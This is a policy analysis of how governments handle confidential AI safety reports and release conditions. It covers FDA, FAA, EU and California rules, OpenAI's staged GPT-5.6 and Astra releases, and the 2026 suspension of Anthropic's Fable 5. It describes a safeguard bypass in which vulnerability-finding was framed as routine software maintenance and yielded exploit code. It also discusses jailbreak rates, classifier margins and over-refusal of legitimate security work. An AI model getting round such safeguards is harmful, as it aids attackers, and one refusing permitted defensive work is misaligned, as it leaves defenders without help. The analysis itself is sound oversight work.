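What the FDA keeps confidential about a medical device changes over the device's life. It generally keeps the data in a pending application confidential, including trade secrets about manufacturing. Once it approves a high-risk device, it publishes a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness. It also puts reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in a public database, after removing trade secrets and patients' details. But it has treated manufacturers' annual reports as confidential, including one in which Guidant described short circuits in its implanted defibrillators.

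Federal law restricts how the FDA shares device makers' trade secrets with other agencies, but it lets the FDA use them in its own proceedings. The law therefore gives manufacturers some protection from competitors but very little from the FDA, which can also warn the public about an imminent danger to health.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and they may ask only for information they strictly need. They can still exchange information with each other, issue warnings, and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The article does not limit enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office can investigate and fine a company that reports a problem to it.

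EU law on access to documents also lets a requester argue that an overriding public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests, an argument that is not available under Exemption 4.

California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, and developers' summaries of risk from using their models internally, from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. The office or the state attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The law does not bar officials from using a report against the company that sent it.

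### A safeguard that fails 3 times in 100

Suppose a developer privately tells CAISI that testers got past a model's safeguard against questions about biological weapons in 3 of 100 attempts. The model is a few weeks from release.

A 3% success rate is harder to interpret than it looks. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries 23 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50. If the rate comes from only 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 8%. If the same three prompts work every time, the average hardly matters to anyone who knows them. The developer's report might contain the rate, the prompts or both, and publishing the prompts is much more dangerous than publishing the rate.

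The table shows what could happen to the report under each set of rules. The aviation and device rows show what could happen if those rules covered AI models.

| Rules | Who in government could see it | Who could publish it | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arrangements for AI | CAISI and other agencies, with no published limit on sharing | The developer, or CAISI if its agreement allows, though CAISI could probably refuse a FOIA request | CAISI could only advise, but other agencies could use their existing powers |
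| FAA rules | The FAA, and agencies that give written assurances | The FAA, on the limited grounds in its rules | The FAA, within any separate limits on enforcement |
| FDA rules | The FDA, with restrictions on sharing trade secrets | The FDA, in a summary after approval or in an urgent warning | The FDA, which could refuse approval |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The Commission, if it issued a warning that protected trade secrets | The Commission, which could demand changes, restrict the model or fine the company |
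| California, SB 53 | Nobody automatically, because the result is not a critical safety incident | The developer, which must publish a summary of its risk assessment if it is large enough | The attorney general, if the developer broke one of the law's own duties |

In Washington, CAISI might discuss the report with the other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. It could then reach the White House and the Super Intelligence Force, where the chair of the FTC has a seat, without anyone publishing it. If the developer had advertised its safeguard as reliable, the FTC might see the 3% figure as evidence that the company had deceived its customers. No public rule would prevent this. The company could face an investigation because of its own report even if the government kept any promise not to publish it.

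### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Supporters of secrecy argue mainly that companies will be less candid if the public can read their reports. Much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in saying so, but some airlines' decision to keep flight data on their own premises also supports the claim. Making reports compulsory might not solve the problem. When commenters proposed that, the FAA replied that companies under a legal duty tend to report only what the rule requires. But it also admitted that it had received quite a lot of volunteered information over the years without offering protection. Secrecy probably matters most for detailed, routine data, and less for a serious danger that a company would want to report anyway.

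Trade secrets are a narrower concern. A full account of a failed safeguard may show competitors how the developer built its classifiers or trained the model to refuse, and may show attackers how to defeat these protections. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered 23 experts' views on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A full report might include an agent's memory, its permissions and a log of its actions. Every agency that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from, which is a reason to limit sharing as well as publication.

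Opponents of secrecy reply that people cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. How much this matters depends on the flaw. If a flaw lets attackers take over an AI agent, a business that knows about it can cut the agent's access to email and payments until the developer fixes it. If a safeguard fails to block questions about biological weapons, ordinary users can do very little to protect themselves and depend on the developer and the government to deal with the problem.

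Outsiders need to be able to judge the government's response, and secrecy does the most damage there. Newspapers and other critics of the FAA's rule said the public needed to see how the agency dealt with safety problems. The FAA agreed, but gave priority to obtaining the information. One commenter asked the agency to allow disclosures that would show what it had already done to correct a danger. The FAA declined, saying that once someone has fixed the problem, there is probably no safety reason to release the report. Under that approach, the public may never find out whether officials acted quickly or ignored a warning for months.

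The nuclear industry shows why the concern is realistic. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports. These were different from the incident reports in the Critical Mass case, and the NRC had its own inspectors. Still, a regulator can obtain candid information by keeping it secret and then make little use of it. In this case, it took an auditor with access to the agency to establish that. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", with independent evaluations and whistleblower protections alongside public information from developers.

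Officials could satisfy much of both arguments by treating parts of the 3-in-100 report differently. The case for keeping the prompts secret is strong at least until the developer has fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if the prompts would work on other models. The case for hiding the report's date, the general type of weakness and what officials did about it is much weaker. Officials could follow the FAA's practice of publishing summaries without names, but this would protect AI developers less well than airlines, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and readers could often guess which one had made the report.

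## Conditions on who may use a model and when

An official who has read a worrying test result may accept the model's release if only certain customers get it at first. No American agency has a general power to impose such a condition on an AI model, but OpenAI agreed to one in June 2026 when the Trump administration asked.

### Why a company agrees

A request is sometimes reasonable, since officials may know about attacks that the developer doesn't, and a two-week delay is worthwhile if it prevents a serious attack. But a company also has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

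A developer that refuses a government's conditions could lose government business. The US government's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk arose from a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal soon afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the deal "was definitely rushed" and said he had wanted to calm the conflict. The dispute did not involve test results, so it is not evidence that officials trade contracts for limits on a release. But every developer with federal customers has now seen that a refusal can put that business at risk.

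The prospect of a harsher measure also gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict giving a technology to foreigners, to ban foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models, and Anthropic had taken both offline. OpenAI could foresee the same treatment even if officials never threatened it. But fear is probably not the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on its next release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

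### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a family of three models, of which Sol was the strongest. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology, asked the company to offer it at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

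The White House had already previewed the model's capabilities. Axios' source gave its "Mythos-like" capability as the reason for the request and said officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Neither side has said which test results officials had. OpenAI published some of its own test results in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and they partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with the Mythos preview while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

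On that evidence, OpenAI placed Sol below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties its safety measures to what a model can do. The government asked for a limit on Sol even though it had not reached that level. The request and the rating don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI itself cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

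Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", while OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company also said that it sent names and officials gave feedback. The right to veto customers would give officials much more power than the right to be told their names, and it isn't publicly known whether officials rejected anyone. OpenAI did not name the partners, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, put their number at about 20.

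It was also unclear whose approval would be enough, unlike in a licensing system, where a company knows which office issues the licence. OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays The Information's reporting.

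### The legal basis

No official publicly cited a statute for the request, though a request doesn't need one. OpenAI connected it to the executive order of 2 June, whose framework the agencies had not yet written. The closest the order comes to such a request is a clause on choosing "trusted partners" jointly with developers. That clause covers who may have a model early and does not mention withholding it from everyone else in the meantime.

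Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If OpenAI had thought officials were breaking the order's promise of a voluntary process, it could not have sued on the order alone. Other laws let companies challenge the final decisions of federal agencies, but a court would first have to find that an agency had made such a decision.

When news spread on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This seems right as a statement of law, but it leaves out a good deal about the previous two weeks, because OpenAI had publicly announced that it was holding the model back at the government's request.

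### Two objections

OpenAI complied with the limit but said in its announcement that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company called it a short-term step towards wider availability and said it wanted a repeatable process for future models.

Altman's personal objection was narrower. In an X post quoted on SmarterX's company blog, he wrote that a required preview period for extended red teaming "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

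He was right to separate delaying a release from choosing the first customers. A delay gives testers the time they need with a model before the public gets it, whoever the first customers are. Choosing the customers is harder to justify. It may have a security purpose, if officials know which firms protect power grids or which ones foreign spies have penetrated. But it also gives some businesses a better tool than their competitors have, and a security firm left off the list in June could not find out why. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics warn that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government decide who reaches the market. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

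### How the limit ended

The preview began on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman talked with Lutnick and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 9 July, OpenAI released all three models to the public.

Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during these talks, but Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not detail them, which leaves the biggest gap in the public account. The condition served its safety purpose if the changes fixed weaknesses that CAISI had found, but if they were minor, the government delayed a product for two weeks for little benefit. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human red teaming for the preview anyway, so some of the improvements might have happened without government involvement.

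### Whose decision were the limits on GPT-6 Astra?

Less than two months later OpenAI limited another model, and this time the decision appears to have been its own.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the work and added testing and security, as its own framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

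OpenAI then split the product into a public version trained to refuse dangerous cyber requests and a version with the full capabilities, which only a small group of "alpha testers" would get. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

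The administration reviewed Astra before its release. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling the review voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it." Neither he nor OpenAI's announcements attributed the cyber limits to the government. In June, OpenAI had disclosed the government's request in its launch announcement, and it had reason to do so again if officials had asked for something its customers would dislike. The limits also follow from a policy that OpenAI had published before the review. This evidence suggests that OpenAI chose the limits itself, but it doesn't prove it, because the White House has not published the framework for these reviews and a private suggestion might leave no trace.

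The June limit kept most customers from using GPT-5.6 at all, while in September OpenAI released Astra widely and held back one set of abilities. The narrower limit is a better fit for a danger confined to one field, but it can still hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra might refuse legitimate security work. Hugging Face said that Anthropic's models had refused to help while it was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July, and that it had to turn to an open-source Chinese model. Astra also still complied with some inappropriate requests. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations it refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for Sol.

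### The FDA's formal conditions

The FDA doesn't have to rely on a manufacturer's goodwill, because federal law lets it attach conditions to a medical device in several ways.

The FDA can approve a high-risk medical device on condition that the maker carries out further studies, called post-approval studies, once the device is on sale. It writes this requirement into the approval and can withdraw the approval if the maker fails to carry out the studies.

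Problems with medical devices often appear only after approval, and section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order surveillance of certain devices already in use. These include devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences and those meant to stay in the body for more than a year. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and must begin surveillance within 15 months of the order. The FDA can normally require up to 36 months of surveillance. For a longer period, it needs the maker's agreement or must go through a dispute procedure.

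The agency can also restrict a device's sale, distribution or use if it could not otherwise be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. This is the closest of the three to what the White House wanted from OpenAI, since it lets the agency decide who may obtain the product and on what terms.

### Essure

The FDA used all three on Essure, a permanent contraceptive. A doctor placed a small metal coil in each fallopian tube, and scar tissue grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. When the FDA approved Essure in 2002, it required the maker, Conceptus, to keep following the women in its clinical trials and to study how reliably newly trained doctors placed the coils. Bayer bought Conceptus in 2013.

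By then women were reporting lasting pain, coils that had moved or pierced an organ, and unintended pregnancies. The FDA took the complaints to a public meeting of its expert advisers in September 2015. In February 2016 it ordered Bayer under section 522 to compare women who had Essure with women who had their tubes closed by surgery. It also had Bayer add a prominent warning to the label, along with a checklist of risks for doctors to discuss with patients.

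Doctors could ignore the checklist, and the FDA concluded that some women were still not getting the information. In April 2018 it restricted sales of Essure to doctors and clinics that reviewed the checklist with each patient and gave her the chance to sign it. Three months later Bayer announced it would stop selling the device in the United States at the end of the year. It cited falling sales and stood by the product's safety. The FDA never ordered Essure off the market. Bayer still had to finish the study, and the FDA extended the follow-up from three years to five.

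The voluntary evidence in this case came mostly from patients, who sent in most of the reports that the FDA received in the years just before its order. Bayer's injury reports, the post-approval studies and the 2016 study were all compulsory. Patient reports can reveal a problem, but they don't prove that the device caused the symptoms, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many women had the same trouble and didn't report it. The FDA could use its compulsory powers to seek the missing numbers.

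Bayer could not have avoided the study order by keeping quiet, because the women had already gone to the FDA themselves. With GPT-5.6, there was no comparable group of patients, and the company that faced the condition had voluntarily shown officials what the model could do.

### Four questions for any condition

The table puts the same questions to the two limits on OpenAI's models and to the two main conditions on Essure.

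| | GPT-5.6 preview | Astra's cyber limits | Essure study order, 2016 | Essure sales restriction, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it written? | No published order, only OpenAI's account of a request | Yes, in OpenAI's own announcement | Yes, in an order and a study plan that the FDA approved | Yes, as a condition of approval |
| Who can appeal? | No known procedure | Nobody outside OpenAI has a right to | Bayer, starting within the FDA | Bayer, within the FDA and then in court |
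| What ends it? | More testing and talks, with no published standard | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards | Completion of the study | A change that the FDA approves, or the end of sales |
| Who checks compliance? | OpenAI, with officials seeing the customers' names | OpenAI | The FDA, from Bayer's reports | Bayer checks the clinics, and the FDA checks Bayer |

Compliance is less of a concern for hosted AI models than for medical implants. OpenAI runs its models on servers that it or its partners control, so it can refuse an account or close one at once. Bayer had to rely on thousands of clinics and could not take back a coil that a surgeon had already implanted. An AI developer loses control over access if it publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can then restrict the copies.

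The lack of an end point is a more serious problem. OpenAI waited 13 days, but no public rule would have stopped officials from making it wait 60. According to Smillie, the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in late June, after talks that led the company to add cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's limit lasted into July. There may be a good reason for the difference, but without a published standard neither company could have predicted it.

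The FDA's procedure is far too slow to solve this. Essure had left the American market before the study ordered in 2016 could deliver its full results. Under section 522, a maker has up to 15 months just to begin a study, while OpenAI released Astra ten weeks after it first previewed GPT-5.6. The FDA's paperwork is worth copying, though. A short letter could have named the responsible office, the reason for the limit, the date it would lapse unless renewed, and a person to hear objections. Aircraft owners get much of this from an airworthiness directive, which identifies the aircraft, the work and the deadline. Officials could have sent such a letter without revealing a secret benchmark or delaying their request by more than a day or so.

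It is too early to tell whether conditions like these discourage companies from showing officials their results. Altman said in July that he wanted a process that was "understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next one to go much more smoothly. OpenAI then submitted Astra for review, so a mild and temporary limit did not stop it from cooperating. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's best models offline, and it might have kept cooperating for that reason, however much it disliked the terms.

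## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, privately reported the finding that led to the suspension, first to Anthropic and then to the government. Within about a day, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls so broad that Anthropic switched off both models, its two strongest, worldwide.

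### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Only its safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

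Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities by presenting the task as ordinary software maintenance. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name the companies. All these accounts of the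 calls rest on unnamed sources.

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The company replied that the technique was simple and that other available models could do the same things. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the unnamed people who described the call remembered it correctly, officials wanted a complete withdrawal from the start.

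### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide recall

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this requirement by publishing a rule or by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. In the letter, BIS privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, and the requirement takes effect without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, usually to specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

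Lutnick's letter had no such limits. It required Anthropic to get a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The restriction also applied inside the United States, because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. Some of Anthropic's engineers therefore lost access.

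The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off Americans as well. The company could apply for licences, but Lutnick required an "individually-validated" one, which is a poor fit for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Disobeying could bring criminal and civil penalties.

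The letter gave no factual reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Lutnick did cite two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the online licence application and says the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. The reported terms include no hearing and no procedure for contesting the requirement itself.

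Other departments had no formal say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. An application from Anthropic to serve one foreign customer could therefore have received more formal review than the order that shut down the whole product.

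### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis was plausible but untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that export controls fit a model's weights best. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered that kind of remote service. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law went that far.

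Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce might argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign competitor could train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though someone can reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. BIS has also said that merely potential access is not a "release" of technology.

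Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. That would avoid the problem with access, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The provision on military intelligence also fits poorly, because it concerns a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a British engineer in San Francisco.

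Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated instead of suing. The blogger thezvi thought the company would probably win if a court considered the merits, but that it would struggle to get that far and would lose most of its hope of a political settlement by trying. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore hold in practice if the company cannot withstand the delay or hostility that a lawsuit would bring. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, did sue, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026).

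### What the two sides dispute

Most of the disputed details come from people who spoke anonymously to Axios, Politico, Semafor or the Wall Street Journal. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) and *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (Financial Express) collect several of their accounts. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware) describes the main on-the-record account from the government's side, a social media post by White House adviser David Sacks.

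| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's or Amazon's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government asked Amazon for its view? | Sacks wrote only that a trusted partner "came forward" after testing, in Tom's Hardware's paraphrase | Yes, according to an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions. Amazon said governments often seek its counsel and declined to give details |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix or withdraw the model? | Yes, according to Sacks | Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to count as a full jailbreak, according to unnamed sources |
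| How much notice did Anthropic have? | Hours of talks, according to an unnamed official, or nearly 24 hours, according to others | 90 minutes from a call at 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an unnamed source |
| Had a Chinese group gained access? | Officials suspected so, according to unnamed sources | A spokesperson said the White House had not raised it in talks about the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks access from China |

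Amazon's role matters because answering a government request is different from volunteering a competitor's or partner's fault. Accounts of what Jassy did conflict too. The Financial Times reported that he raised general concerns about frontier models and did not focus on Anthropic, while Herrera and Nolan's sources say he told Bessent about the bypass. Both accounts could be partly true if he discussed both subjects and officials remembered the more alarming one.

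Sacks is a named source, but he did not claim to have taken part in the calls. He began his post by saying he had talked to people inside and outside government and would set out what he believed to be true. His central claim is still hard to dismiss, because Anthropic kept Fable online until the letter arrived and publicly disputed that the finding justified a recall. The disagreement is mostly about whether anything needed urgent fixing. An unnamed source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

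The accounts of the notice period can be partly reconciled. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came, so officials evidently kept talking after it passed. The claim of "nearly 24 hours" is less convincing, because Herrera and Nolan date the government's first contact with Anthropic about the finding to Friday. Amazon first raised it with officials on Thursday, so they could have spent most of that time discussing it among themselves, which Anthropic would not have seen as notice.

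The suspicion about China may stem from an earlier dispute. The Washington Post reported that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to thezvi, The Verge later concluded that the reports of Chinese access had confused an earlier incident of this kind with the Fable bypass.

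The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion for controls the agency already wanted. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which did not depend on the safeguards Amazon had bypassed.

### The technical evidence

Anthropic produced most of the public evidence about how dangerous the bypass was. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

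Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Her *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, from Luta Security, argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Moussouris has held government advisory roles and believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. But Anthropic chose her, so her review was not fully independent.

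Anthropic's account also became slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention until its 30 June post that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one vulnerability.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new against the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what the bypass might do against a harder target. An official could reasonably worry less about those particular flaws than about a model with Mythos's abilities doing something its safeguards should have blocked. thezvi considers this objection and proposes taking real, unpatched software in which Mythos can find a flaw that weaker models miss, then testing whether someone using the bypass on Fable can find it too. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no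 abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for earlier models. According to Anthropic, the technique Amazon used to bypass the classifiers stayed within that margin. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, would unlock a range of them. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable by 30 June.

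The word "jailbreak" therefore doesn't distinguish a classifier failure from an increase in danger. By Anthropic's account, Amazon had found a failure that added hardly any danger. A government that treats every such failure as a reason to withdraw a model would punish a company for blocking a broad range of requests, because the more harmless requests a classifier has to block, the more chances testers have to find one it misses.

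Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable notifies the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. At a 1% failure rate, someone would need about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic said that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block others.

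The fix also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this and promised to reduce them, but it gave no false alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection is worth the disruption. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but her warning that a fix would hinder legitimate work was at least partly right.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the company under scrutiny, however, and the White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the order seems at odds with the view of the Commerce Department's own testers, who thought well even of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

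It is also unclear what the government knew on 12 June. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI could have relied on work from before the launch, but according to the reported timeline, it had barely a day to examine Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent his letter.

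### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal to restore access and a way to judge how serious future jailbreaks were.

Commerce first eased the suspension on Friday 26 June, for Mythos 5, the less protected model. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and also allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models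 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Restoring the more dangerous version first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it, because they could check a list of organisations but not the members of the public who used Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. He referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the wrong users would get them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, a White House official insisted that companies needed no such approval.

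Lutnick's letter recorded three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, as Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes it:

- proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models
- work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- inform the government of any malicious activity

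Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day:

- It would give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards for independent testing. It would also join the software-flaw clearinghouse set up under the June executive order.
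- It would create teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for official tests.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The two lists overlap but don't match. Lutnick wanted to hear about "any malicious activity", while Anthropic promised to report "significant" jailbreaks and misuse. For a company with very many users, the first standard could mean constant reports and the second only a few each month. Neither list sets a deadline or a penalty. The order covered two models, but it also led to a promise about future ones, which gave officials a say over those models that they had not claimed in the letter of 12 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the conditions as reading like "the price of getting back online".

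Anthropic's proposal for an industry scale of jailbreak severity addressed the dispute more directly, because on 12 June the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious. Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Was the order proportionate?

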